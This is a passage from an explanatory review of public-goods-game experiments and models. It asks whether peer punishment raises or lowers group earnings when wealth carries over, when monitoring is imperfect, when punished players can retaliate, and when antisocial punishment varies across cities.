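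But punishment must also help a group compete with other groups. In the version of the theory Guala describes, richer and more productive societies replace poorer ones. If punishment leaves a group poorer on average, groups that don't punish should replace it, and the theory no longer explains why people punish. The ten-round experiments seemed to show that punishment does leave groups poorer, so the result from longer games mattered a great deal. Fifty rounds in a laboratory are still very few compared with the life of a community, but they show that the early losses don't have to last.

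Group-selection models differ in how much they depend on wealth. Boyd and colleagues linked a group's survival to how well its members follow its norms, so higher contributions might improve a group's chance of survival even if its net earnings fell. Higher earnings are also not enough for group selection. Guala points out that groups must also differ from one another and be fairly closed to newcomers, and that punishment can uphold harmful rules as easily as useful ones. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) offers a rival account in which modest punishment can produce much cooperation without selection between groups. On that account, a group's average earnings matter less to explaining how punishment evolved.

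### When losses carry over

In all the experiments so far, players received fresh tokens every round. A player who lost 12 tokens to punishment still began the next round with the same endowment as everyone else. Outside the laboratory, people who lose resources to punishment often have less to contribute afterwards, as do those who spend resources punishing them.

Gächter and colleagues studied this at Maastricht University. Their players were in fixed groups of four, started with 20 tokens each, and carried what they held at the end of each round into the next. The pool multiplied contributions by 1.5, so the wealth of a group that contributed everything would grow by half each round. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. The table gives each group's total wealth at the end of the game. A group that never contributed or punished would have finished with the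 80 tokens it started with.

| Rounds | Punishment | Groups | Mean | Median | Poorest group | Richest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 23 | 440 | 299 | 158 | 1,663 |
| 10 | Yes | 21 | 540 | 143 | 0 | 2,724 |
| 15 | No | 15 | 1,503 | 422 | 155 | 8,687 |
| 15 | Yes | 15 | 713 | 248 | 0 | 5,096 |

The median group was much poorer with punishment in both the ten-round and fifteen-round games. In the ten-round game, the mean was higher with punishment because a few groups became very rich, but not significantly so. Gächter and colleagues conclude that punishment lowered average wealth in the fifteen-round game, the opposite of what happened in the longer game in Nottingham. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because a regression showed a significant difference but a comparison of the groups' ranks did not (p = 0.37). With fifteen groups in each condition,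 a few rich ones can also change the mean a lot. It is safer to conclude that punishment did not make groups richer and that it ruined some of them.

Losing tokens early in this game reduces final earnings more than losing them late, because lost tokens can no longer grow. Groups with punishment contributed about 60% of what they had, so their tokens grew by about 30% per round. At that rate, the 4 tokens that a punishment point destroys in round 1 would have become 42 by the end of round 10.

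But compounding also works in favour of punishment, because a group that contributes more grows faster. Without punishment, contributions in the ten-round game settled at about 35% of wealth, which gives growth of 17.5% per round. Suppose punishment destroyed 40% of a group's wealth once, at the start, and then kept contributions at 60%. The group would catch up with an unpunished group in about five rounds. So carrying wealth over does not by itself rule out a long-run gain from punishment. However, some groups went on punishing until they had almost nothing left. A group with no tokens can't grow, and Gächter and colleagues note that such groups could not recover even in a very long game.

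Inequality made matters worse. A free-rider finishes a round richer than the contributors and can spend that money on punishing them, while they have less to spend on punishing back. In the ten-round games with punishment, groups that ended up poor were more than twice as unequal by the second round as groups that ended up rich. In the games without punishment, inequality at that stage was the same in both kinds of group. The unsuccessful groups also did most of their punishing at the beginning, when each lost token reduced their future growth the most.

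To check whether carrying wealth over explained the result, Gächter and colleagues looked at data from a ten-round experiment in nearby Bonn that used the same endowment and punishment ratio but gave participants fresh tokens each round. Punishment clearly increased accumulated earnings in that experiment. The participants differed and the MPCR was slightly higher, but this is the closest available comparison.

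Rockenbach and Wolff (2019), in *The Dose Does it*, used a longer game of twenty rounds with a milder form of carry-over. Every player received 2 new tokens each round, so they could start again after a heavy loss. Punishment cost about a third of what it took from the target, and proportionally more when the punishment was large. Final wealth was no higher with punishment than without it (p = 0.73). Members contributed a slightly larger share of their wealth when they could punish, but their spending on punishment cancelled the benefit. One group with punishment contributed a far larger share than the average control group for most of the game, but finished about as poor as the second-poorest control group.

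Rich and poor groups differed in how they began. When high contributors punished in round one, retaliation usually followed within two rounds, and groups with early retaliation tended to finish poorer. Groups did well when members punished sparingly and the punished members did not retaliate. Rockenbach and Wolff infer that a group needs a shared idea of how much punishment is appropriate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from nine groups.

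Two features of Rockenbach and Wolff's design make it hard to attribute the whole result to carry-over. Players kept the same identifying letter throughout, so they could pursue a grudge from one round to the next. Experimenters in Nottingham and Melbourne prevented this by giving players new numbers every round. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis allowed retaliation, the long-run gain disappeared even with fresh tokens. The payment rule may also have mattered, because it made losing tokens less serious for players than the token totals imply. Rockenbach and Wolff converted tokens to euros by raising each player's final total to the power 2/7, so a player who lost half of that total lost only 18% of their pay.

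None of these experiments ran a fifty-round game in which wealth carried over, so they do not rule out a gain over a longer period. They do weaken the link between the Nottingham result and the evolutionary theories. Rockenbach and Wolff give the example of a hunter who attacks a fellow hunter for shirking. The next day both have less energy, the group catches less, and everyone is weaker for the hunt after that. The evolutionary theories are mainly about small societies living close to subsistence, where people do not get a fixed new endowment each day like the 20 tokens an experimenter hands out each round.

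## Does the long-run gain survive mistakes and retaliation?

In the Nottingham experiment, players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and they could not find out who had punished them. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes punish the wrong person, and those they punish often know who did it. Later experimenters added each of these complications to games long enough that punishment could leave groups better off.

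### When contributors look like free-riders

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, kept the Nottingham groups of three, the fifty rounds and the MPCR of 0.5, but their 339 students in Sydney could contribute either all 20 tokens or none. Half of the conditions had imperfect monitoring, in which a contributor had a 10% chance each round of appearing to the group as a non-contributor. Players who kept their tokens always appeared as non-contributors. Everyone knew these odds, and earnings depended on what players had actually contributed.

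Some groups could not punish, some could punish at the usual ratio of 1:3, and some could punish at 1:6. Each condition had 18 to 20 groups. The first three columns of figures in the table are published averages per person per round. The other columns show the results of applying the accounting rule to compare each condition with the control that had the same kind of monitoring.

| Errors | Punishment | Contribution | Points bought | Net earnings | Gain from extra contributions | Loss to punishment | Net change |
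|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5.59 | – | 22.80 | – | – | – |
| No | 1:3 | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 | 3.41 | 2.56 | +0.86 |
| No | 1:6 | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 | 6.01 | 3.36 | +2.65 |
| Yes | None | 4.04 | – | 22.02 | – | – | – |
| Yes | 1:3 | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 | 2.78 | 5.80 | −2.92 |
| Yes | 1:6 | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 | 6.00 | 4.55 | +1.46 |

(With errors at 1:3, the calculated loss is about 0.1 too high, probably because players at that ratio could not lose more to punishment than they had earned in the round.)

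Punishment raised contributions significantly in all four cases, but its effect on earnings is less certain. Without errors, the gain in earnings is significant at 1:6 (p = 0.035) but not at 1:3 (p = 0.74). The gain at 1:3 is also much smaller than the roughly 3 tokens in Nottingham, so the long-run gain at that ratio is in some doubt even without errors.

With errors, groups at 1:3 earned significantly less than groups at 1:6 (p = 0.033) and less than groups at 1:3 without errors (p = 0.024). A regression on the earnings in every round shows that they also earned less than their own control, significant at the 5% level, but a comparison of the groups' ranks shows no significant difference (p = 0.32). Ambrus and Greiner's conclusion that ordinary punishment lowers earnings under imperfect monitoring therefore depends on the regression. The gain at 1:6 with errors is not significant, so they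 treat it as roughly zero.

Groups without punishment earned about the same with errors as without them (p = 0.51). At 1:3, however, errors made the net effect of punishment 3.8 tokens worse, mostly because members punished more heavily. Smaller gains from contributions account for only about 0.6 tokens of that. Groups with both errors and 1:3 punishment ended up with less than the 20 tokens per round that each member would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

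### Why punishment did not die out

Most of this extra punishment did not go to contributors with false records. With errors at 1:3, players contributed 48% of the time, so false records made up about 5% of all records. Players who appeared as non-contributors received 2.24 points on average. If contributors with false records received the same, they accounted for 0.11 of the 1.45 points per person. Those 0.11 points would have cost the group about 0.4 tokens per person per round.

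Even with these mistakes, a group that kept contributing would have earned much more than the control. If all three members contributed in every round and still gave 2.24 points to anyone who appeared not to have done so, each member would lose 0.9 tokens per round on average and earn 29.1, compared with 22.02 in the control.

Real players who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round, and the effect was stronger the more punishment points they had received. The effect was weaker for contributors wrongly recorded as not contributing, perhaps because they could see why they had been punished. If nobody punished them, the false record made no difference to what they did next. Ambrus and Greiner also suggest that errors made punishment less effective against real free-riders, but they found no significant difference in their regression.

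Errors also gave players a continuing reason to punish. Even if all three members always contribute, at least one looks like a free-rider in 27% of rounds (13 or 14 out of fifty). Without errors, groups that began and ended with full contributions never punished, but with errors at 1:3, no group began and ended that way. Contributions fell between the middle and the later rounds, punishment continued throughout, and earnings levelled off in the second half, so a longer game would probably not have turned the loss into a gain.

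The 1:6 groups reached high contributions despite the errors. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping the endowment, but a player who appeared to have kept it lost about 10 tokens to punishment at 1:6, compared with at most 6.7 at 1:3. But because the 1:6 groups had fewer real free-riders, nearly three in ten of their records of non-contribution were false, compared with fewer than one in ten at 1:3. Each point aimed at a wrongly accused contributor also destroyed 7 tokens at 1:6, compared with 4 at 1:3.

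### More doubt, more punishment

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied how often players saw wrong information about each other's contributions. Groups of four in Bonn played ten-round games with an MPCR of 0.4 and a punishment ratio of 1:3. Players saw another member's true contribution with a probability of 100%, 90% or 50%, and otherwise saw a random number, so a free-rider could look generous and a contributor could look selfish. One control group played without punishment at the 50% level. The data for a control with accurate information came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

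There were twelve groups in each of the new conditions. The last two columns show normalised efficiency, on which full cooperation scores 1.

| Information | Punishment | Contribution | Points bought per person | Efficiency, rounds 1–5 | Efficiency, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Yes | 16.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 90% correct | Yes | 16.4 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 50% correct | Yes | 11.3 | 1.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
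| Always correct | No | 9.2 | – | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 50% correct | No | 8.8 | – | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Grechenig and colleagues expected players to punish less when they might be punishing the wrong person. Instead, players punished at 25% of opportunities when half of the information was wrong, compared with 13% when it was always correct. They used fewer points each time, 1.8 instead of 2.2, but this reduction was too small to offset the greater frequency.

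When half of the information was wrong, players who could punish earned 31.2 tokens per round, compared with 35.3 in the control (p = 0.007). By the accounting rule, extra contributions added 1.5 tokens and punishment destroyed 5.5. Players could have avoided the loss by never punishing.

Errors in 10% of cases left contributions almost as high as with perfect information, so a study that measured only cooperation would have missed the harm. Efficiency rose in the second half of the game when the information was always correct, but not when 10% of it was wrong. In those later rounds, groups with 10% errors did not differ significantly in efficiency from groups without punishment. They were less efficient than groups with perfect information, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Ten rounds are too few to show how that gap would have developed, but the fifty rounds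 in Sydney suggest that it would not have closed.

Punished players in Bonn made no clear allowance for honest mistakes. For each punishment point they received, players who had contributed less than the group average gave 0.72 tokens more in the next round, while those who had contributed the average or more gave 0.47 tokens less. The error rate did not significantly change either response. On these figures, punishment raises contributions in the next round only if at least 40% of the points go to below-average contributors, and that share must be considerably higher for punishment to cover its cost. Unlike the players in Sydney, those in Bonn never learned what others had seen, so a punished contributor could not tell an error from spite.

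Grechenig and colleagues, who write for lawyers, argue that groups should not respond to doubt with mild sanctions. They should punish fully when the evidence is good and not at all when it is poor, much as criminal courts demand a high standard of proof. The Sydney results partly fit this argument, because when there were errors, the middle ratio of 1:3 left groups worse off than either harsher punishment or none. However, the two ratios in Sydney differed in the damage done by each point, and players at both still had to act on the same unreliable records.

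### When players can hit back

In the third condition of the thirty-round Melbourne experiment, Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players retaliate. Players kept the same ID number throughout and saw who had punished whom. Whenever anyone bought punishment points, another punishment stage followed, until nobody wanted to punish or nobody could. Players could therefore retaliate at once or in a later round. They could also punish people who had failed to punish a free-rider. The ratio of the punisher's cost to the target's loss was 1:3, as in the condition with a single anonymous stage.

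Retaliation made no difference to average earnings in the first fifteen rounds, when all three conditions were within 0.1 tokens of each other, but it did in the next fifteen.

| Rounds 16–30 | Contribution | Points bought | Net earnings | Gain from extra contributions | Loss to punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | – | 22.67 | – | – | – |
| Single anonymous stage | 14.76 | 0.29 | 27.69 | 6.19 | 1.16 | +5.02 |
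| Retaliation possible | 12.53 | 0.80 | 24.34 | 4.85 | 3.20 | +1.67 |

Punishment fell by about 70% between the two halves when it was anonymous, but by only about 25% when players could retaliate. That accounts for roughly 2 of the 3.4 tokens by which the two conditions differ in the table, and lower contributions account for the rest. (The working paper gives average earnings over all thirty rounds as 23.00 where retaliation was possible. This is probably a misprint, because the averages for the two halves, as well as the contributions and punishment points, all imply 23.9.)

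Much of the later punishment came from feuds in two of the ten groups. In one group, everyone was contributing fully by round 18. In round 19 one member contributed 9 tokens instead of 20, which reduced the group's earnings by 6.6 tokens. Another member spent almost a whole round's earnings on 27 punishment points, destroying 108 tokens, more than the group gained from two rounds of full cooperation. The punished player went back to contributing 20 in the next round but also retaliated with 10 points, and the feud lasted until round 24. Everyone contributed fully during the feud, so it didn't show up in the group's contributions.

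With only ten groups in each condition, a few feuds can change the averages a lot, so the statistical evidence is weak. In rounds 16 to 30, groups that could retaliate did not earn significantly more than the control (p = 0.88), but they did not earn significantly less than the groups with anonymous punishment either (p = 0.33). In the last five rounds, they were 3.2 tokens ahead of the control, with a standard error of 2.2. With retaliation, the long-run gain is too small or too irregular to detect in a sample of this size, but the experiment doesn't show that retaliation eliminates it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of extra punishment stages from that of permanent numbers, because Engelmann and Nikiforakis introduced both together.

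Shorter games give a similar or worse result. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), groups earned less when players could punish and counter-punish than when they couldn't punish at all. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down, so groups paid for punishment but gained little from it.

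Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, repeated the comparison over fifteen rounds with 336 students in York. Some students decided alone, and others decided in teams of three after discussing each decision for a minute. Punishment with counter-punishment did not significantly change earnings for either individuals or teams, but each condition had only ten or twelve groups, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

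None of these experiments combined retaliation with errors. The two may well make each other worse, because a contributor punished by mistake has more reason than a free-rider to retaliate.

### Mistaken reputations in theory

People can lose less by withholding help from free-riders than by punishing them. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, worked out when each response leaves a population better off if reputations are sometimes wrong. In their model, members of a very large population repeatedly meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, or do nothing, or punish, which lowers the donor's payoff by α and the recipient's by β. Everyone then judges the donor good or bad based on the donor's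 action and the recipient's reputation. With probability μ, the whole population adopts the wrong judgement.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 64 possible norms for making these judgements. They found that cooperation can last under two rules of behaviour. Donors help good recipients under both rules, but they refuse to help bad recipients under one and punish them under the other. To last, a rule must be stable, meaning that a single person who departs from it earns less.

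Stability depends on how well reputations reflect behaviour, which the model measures as $q = 1 - 2\mu$. The value of *q* is 1 if judgements are never wrong and 0 if they are random. Refusing to help people with bad reputations is stable if $q > c/b$. Punishing them is stable if *q* exceeds both $c/(b+\beta)$ and $\alpha/(b+\beta)$. Punishment can sustain cooperation with less reliable reputations because a person with a bad reputation loses β as well as the help worth *b*.

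The extra deterrence has a price. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, gives the average payoff under each rule:

$$\text{refusing help: } (1-\mu)(b-c) \qquad \text{punishing: } (1-\mu)(b-c) - \mu(\alpha+\beta)$$

When everyone follows the rule, the only people with bad reputations are the share μ of the population whom others have misjudged. Refusing to help them wastes an opportunity to cooperate. Punishing them does the same and also destroys α + β. So wherever refusing help is stable, it leaves the population better off than punishing does. Punishment can be the best rule only where reputations are too unreliable for refusal to work, and the mistakes that make punishment wasteful are also frequent there.

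Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with *b* = 2, *c* = 1, α = ½ and β = 2. If up to 25% of judgements are wrong, refusing help is best. With 10% errors, for instance, the average payoff is 0.9 for refusing help and 0.65 for punishing. Above about 29%, a population does best if nobody helps or punishes anyone. Punishment is best only between these two thresholds, where its average payoff is at most 0.125, compared with 1 in a population that always cooperates. Making punishment slightly harsher, with β at 2.5, eliminates this range.

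An inefficient rule can still persist, since nobody gains by abandoning it alone. But when Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups with different norms and let members move to the group with the higher payoff, the more efficient norm quickly took over. This result raises the same difficulty for group selection as the short experiments did, and Ambrus and Greiner think their own results weaken the theory in the same way.

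The model applies only partly to the experiments, because players in a public goods game cannot withhold help from a single free-rider. It explains why punishment becomes wasteful when people misjudge one another, but not how a group that shares a pool can do without punishment.

The kind of mistake also matters. Murase added to the model the possibility that others mistake a refusal to help for help, as might happen when free-riders hide what they do. If reputations are otherwise accurate, punishment then becomes the best rule over a much wider range of conditions. With the numbers from the example above, withholding help from free-riders stops sustaining cooperation once half of all refusals are mistaken for help, while punishment sustains it until three quarters are. Punishment also lowers the group's payoff by almost nothing in that case, because hardly anyone gets a bad reputation by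 mistake and the heavier penalty offsets the lower chance of being caught. The errors in the Sydney experiment were all false accusations, the most harmful kind for a group that punishes, and those in Bonn included both kinds, so neither experiment tested what happens when the only errors are free-riders who go undetected.

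## How much do groups lose when cooperators are punished?

In Sydney, players punished some contributors because a false record made them look like free-riders. People also punish contributors whose records are correct. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured how much this varies by running the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities.

The students played the same four-player game as Nikiforakis and Normann's 1:3 groups, in which each point spent on punishment took three points from the person punished. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.4. Their groups stayed fixed for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and nobody learned who had punished them.

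Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition ignores what the rest of the group contributed. If four members contribute 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, it is antisocial for the first to punish the second, even though the second gave less than the group average of 10. In the appendix to *When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman tried a definition based on the group average instead. The shares of punishment that count as misdirected under the two definitions have a correlation of 0.93, so the choice of definition hardly changes how cities compare.

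Players punished free-riders about equally in all 16 cities, but antisocial punishment varied widely. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. Contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston with it. Punishment raised contributions in eleven cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

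### Earnings in each city

The 2008 article gives only the range of earnings across cities. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (Suleiman and Samid, 2021) reanalysed the raw data and reported the average net earnings of four types of player in each city. Weighting those averages by the number of players of each type gives the city's net earnings. The last three columns apply the accounting rule, using the rounds without punishment as the control. All figures are tokens per person per round, and some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

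| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Net earnings with punishment | Gain from extra contributions | Loss to punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 27.9 | 5.2 | 2.9 | +2.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 | +0.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
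| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | −0.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 24.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 7.3 | −6.2 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 7.7 | −6.3 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | −7.5 |
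| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 9.2 | −8.0 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 13.2 | −0.4 | 10.2 | −10.6 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 13.9 | −0.4 | 10.3 | −10.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 11.0 | −0.1 | 15.0 | −15.0 |

Without punishment, students in Boston earned 25.6 tokens and those in Muscat earned 26.0. With punishment, students in Boston earned two and a half times as much as those in Muscat, a ratio that National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* also reports. On the normalised scale, Boston's score rose from 0.47 to 0.66 and Muscat's fell from 0.50 to −0.75, although contributions in Muscat barely changed.

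In nine of the cities, the net change was between a gain of 2.3 tokens and a loss of 1.4. In the other seven, players lost at least 6 tokens. The published averages don't show whether each city's change is statistically significant, and with as few as ten groups in a city, the small gains and losses may be due to chance.

The control is also imperfect, because the rounds without punishment always came first, as Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) explain in *Culture and cooperation*. Contributions might have gone on falling in another ten such rounds, which would make the true losses smaller than those in the table. But earnings without punishment cannot fall below 20 tokens per person, and players in six cities earned less than that with it. (The Athens figure may be too low, because the published earnings of five players there, 0.11 tokens per round, look like a misprint. Correcting them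 could not bring the city's average above 17.)

In a longer game, groups in the nine cities of the first cluster, where contributions rose a lot, could well have recovered their early losses. Groups in the other seven cities would have been much less likely to do so. Even if players there had stopped punishing altogether and kept contributing the same amounts, they would have earned at most 1.4 tokens more per round than in the control.

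The long experiments found gains over fifty rounds in Nottingham and thirty in Melbourne, which had less antisocial punishment than any other city here except Boston. They did not test whether groups like those in Muscat or Samara would recover.

### How the losses arise

Punishing contributors destroys earnings directly. It can also make those contributors give less, and it weakens free-riders' incentive to give more. The table below shows each of these losses for an invented group of four playing the same game as the students.

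| Situation | Average contribution | Points bought per person | Net earnings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish | 8 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Members punish only free-riders | 14 | 0.5 | 26.4 |
| They also punish contributors | 14 | 1.0 | 24.4 |
| Punished contributors give less | 12 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Free-riders stop responding, so members punish them more | 9 | 1.5 | 19.4 |

Punishing only free-riders leaves this group 1.6 tokens per person better off. Once members also punish contributors, the direct cost of that punishment is enough to turn the gain into a small loss. In the last row, members earn less than their 20-token endowment, even though they still contribute more than they did without punishment.

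In the real data, the direct loss from antisocial punishment is large. Players in Muscat spent 52% of their punishment on people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and players in Athens spent 62%. Each player in Muscat lost 15 tokens per round to punishment, roughly 8 of them to this antisocial kind. The other 7 were lost to the punishment of free-riders, which did not raise contributions overall.

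Punished contributors also give less afterward, but this loses the group less than the punishment itself. In the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Fu and Putterman estimate that each point of it led the target to contribute 0.24 tokens less in the next round. The group loses 0.14 tokens as a result. Even if the reduction lasted nine rounds, the group would lose only 1.3 tokens, compared with the 4 that the point destroyed immediately.

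The response also varied between cities. In 12 of the 16, players who received antisocial punishment did not tend to contribute less afterwards (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013, *Homo homini lupus?*). The punisher was anonymous, so some players may have assumed that a more generous member had punished them and that they deserved it. These estimates leave out anyone who contributed less because they feared punishment but had not yet received any, so they probably understate the loss.

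Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute because deterrence depends on the gap between what low and high contributors can expect. Suppose a player expects to receive $P_L$ points after contributing little and $P_H$ points after contributing *d* tokens more. With an MPCR of *m* and a ratio of 1:*k*, the higher contribution pays only if

$$k\,(P_L - P_H) > (1 - m)\,d.$$

In this game, a player who contributes all 20 tokens instead of none earns 12 fewer tokens before punishment. A player who expects five punishment points for free-riding and none for contributing avoids losing 15 tokens by contributing, and so earns more that way. If contributors also receive two points, contributing saves only 9 tokens, so free-riding earns more even though the group punishes more.

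The data fit this explanation. Fu and Putterman estimate that when a higher contributor punished a lower one, the target gave 0.93 tokens more per punishment point in the next round in the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, but only 0.44 more in the other eight. If those increases lasted, the group would recover the 4 tokens destroyed by each point after about 7 rounds in the cities with less antisocial punishment and 15 in the others. In a ten-round game, even punishing free-riders therefore probably reduced the group's total earnings in the cities with more antisocial punishment.

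Low contributors tend to move towards the group average anyway, which could inflate both estimates. But the difference between the two sets of cities remains when Fu and Putterman allow for each player's rank in the group. Herrmann and colleagues also found that below-average contributors responded less to punishment in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87). They suggest that people in some cities may also respond less because they feel less ashamed when others punish them. The experiment can't separate the effect of shame from that of the weaker incentive.

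The net effect of punishment was 17.4 tokens worse in Muscat than in Boston. Smaller gains from contributions account for 5.3 of those tokens, and heavier punishment accounts for the other 12.1.

### Civic norms, the rule of law and trust

Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of each society that might predict antisocial punishment. They measured norms of civic cooperation with World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They measured the rule of law with an index of how much people trust and obey a country's rules, courts and police.

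Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. People punished free-riders more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but the rule of law made no significant difference. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law complement each other, so peer punishment is least reliable where the law is weak and people most need an alternative.

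The statistical support for this is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the regressions treat each group of four as an independent observation, while the two indicators vary only between the 15 countries. Antisocial punishment also correlates with several other national characteristics, such as collectivism, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Even a clear correlation would not show that weak rule of law causes people to punish contributors.

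Culture affected contributions much more when players could punish. *Culture and cooperation* groups the 16 cities into six cultural areas and finds that these explain 3.9% of the variation in contributions without punishment and 21.3% with it. In both cases, groups within the same area differed more than the areas did, so a city's average is a poor guide to how any one group there will do.

Trust is another possible explanation. In a 2013 meta-analysis of experiments from 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raised cooperation more where trust was high. People in these societies may expect others to contribute and to punish only those who don't. Trust probably overlaps with the civic norms and rule of law that Herrmann and colleagues emphasise, so this result makes it harder to isolate the effects of those two. The finding also concerns cooperation, not net earnings.

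### Who punishes contributors?

Suleiman and Samid dispute the usual explanation, that free-riders hit back at the cooperators they suspect of punishing them. They sorted players into those who never punished, those who punished only people who gave less than they did, those who punished only people who gave as much as they did or more, and those who punished both groups. Few players in any city punished only equal or higher contributors. Cities differed mainly in how many players punished both groups, from 11% in Boston to 55% in Athens and 63% in Muscat.

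Suleiman and Samid call these players norm-keepers, because they seem to object when others contribute either more or less than they do. In a separate experiment in Haifa, norm-keepers in fixed groups spent 1.34 tokens per round punishing lower contributors and 1.58 punishing those who contributed as much as they did or more. Punishment spread that evenly costs a lot and gives people little reason to contribute more.

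Herrmann and colleagues favour revenge as the explanation for antisocial punishment, and Sylwester and colleagues favour competition for status. However, Suleiman and Samid note that having been punished was a significant predictor of antisocial punishment in only two of the eight cities where contributors fared worst.

It is unclear whether punishment works mainly by deterring free-riders. Across the 16 cities, the extra contributions came mostly from players who never punished or who punished only lower contributors. These players gave much more as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. If punishment works mainly through these players, antisocial punishment may do much of its damage by discouraging people who would otherwise have contributed more, rather than by failing to reform free-riders.

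However, the four types partly reflect how much players contributed. Someone who contributes nothing has no lower contributor to punish, so any punishment they hand out counts as antisocial, and a player who contributes everything can never punish a higher contributor. This helps explain why players who punished only lower contributors gave more than those who punished only equals or higher contributors, so the difference doesn't show that the two types responded differently to the threat.

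Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, used a statistical model that accounts for players' contributions to divide the same students into 65% who punish only free-riders and 35% who punish free-riders and contributors alike. Groups made up entirely of the second type earned 15.00 tokens per person per round, 41% less than the 25.49 earned by groups with none of that type.

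Each additional member who punished both free-riders and contributors was associated with 3.15 fewer tokens for everyone in the group, after adjusting for what the group had earned without punishment. That is 12.6 tokens for the whole group, slightly more than one member's share of the gains from full cooperation. But Bruhin and colleagues classified players by their behaviour in the same rounds that produced these earnings. Some players may have punished contributors because their group was already doing badly, so replacing one such member would not necessarily raise the group's earnings by the full 12.6 tokens.

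### Evolution when anyone can punish anyone

Many evolutionary models of punishment, including the one by Boyd and colleagues, assume that only free-riders can be punished. Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010) dropped that assumption in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*. In their model, individuals interact and compete only with their neighbours. In earlier models of this kind, punishment and cooperation could spread together.

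At the usual 1:3 ratio, a punisher gives up 1 unit of payoff to remove 3 from a neighbour, and so ends up 2 better off relative to that neighbour. This matters in local competition, where success is relative. If only free-riders can be punished, cooperators get this advantage. Once free-riders can punish too, they gain the same 2 by punishing cooperators. Rand and colleagues found that evolution could then favour this antisocial punishment, and that punishment no longer promoted cooperation.

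Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, reached a similar result for games that people can decline to join in return for a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, the population cycles. Free-riders exploit cooperators and replace them, people who stay out then do better than a group of free-riders, and cooperators in turn do better together than people who stay out. Punishment that can target only free-riders protects cooperators from being replaced, so cooperation can last.

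Rand and Nowak let cooperators, free-riders and people who stay out punish any of the three types. Each type benefits from punishing the one that would otherwise replace it, so cooperators gain by punishing free-riders, and people who stay out gain by punishing cooperators. Under these rules, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and antisocial punishment was common under a wide range of conditions.

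These results depend on several assumptions. Individuals copy whoever earns more, and new strategies appear at random, so punishing a contributor is as likely to arise as punishing a free-rider. People who stay out of the game can still punish those who play, which is their only defence against cooperators. Individuals also can't build a reputation. If they could, punishing free-riders might bring them more cooperation from future partners, but punishing contributors would not. The models therefore fit anonymous encounters better than small communities whose members know one another. They also don't explain why students in Boston, who were just as anonymous as those in Muscat, mostly left contributors alone.

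## Which features of a setting decide whether punishment helps or harms?

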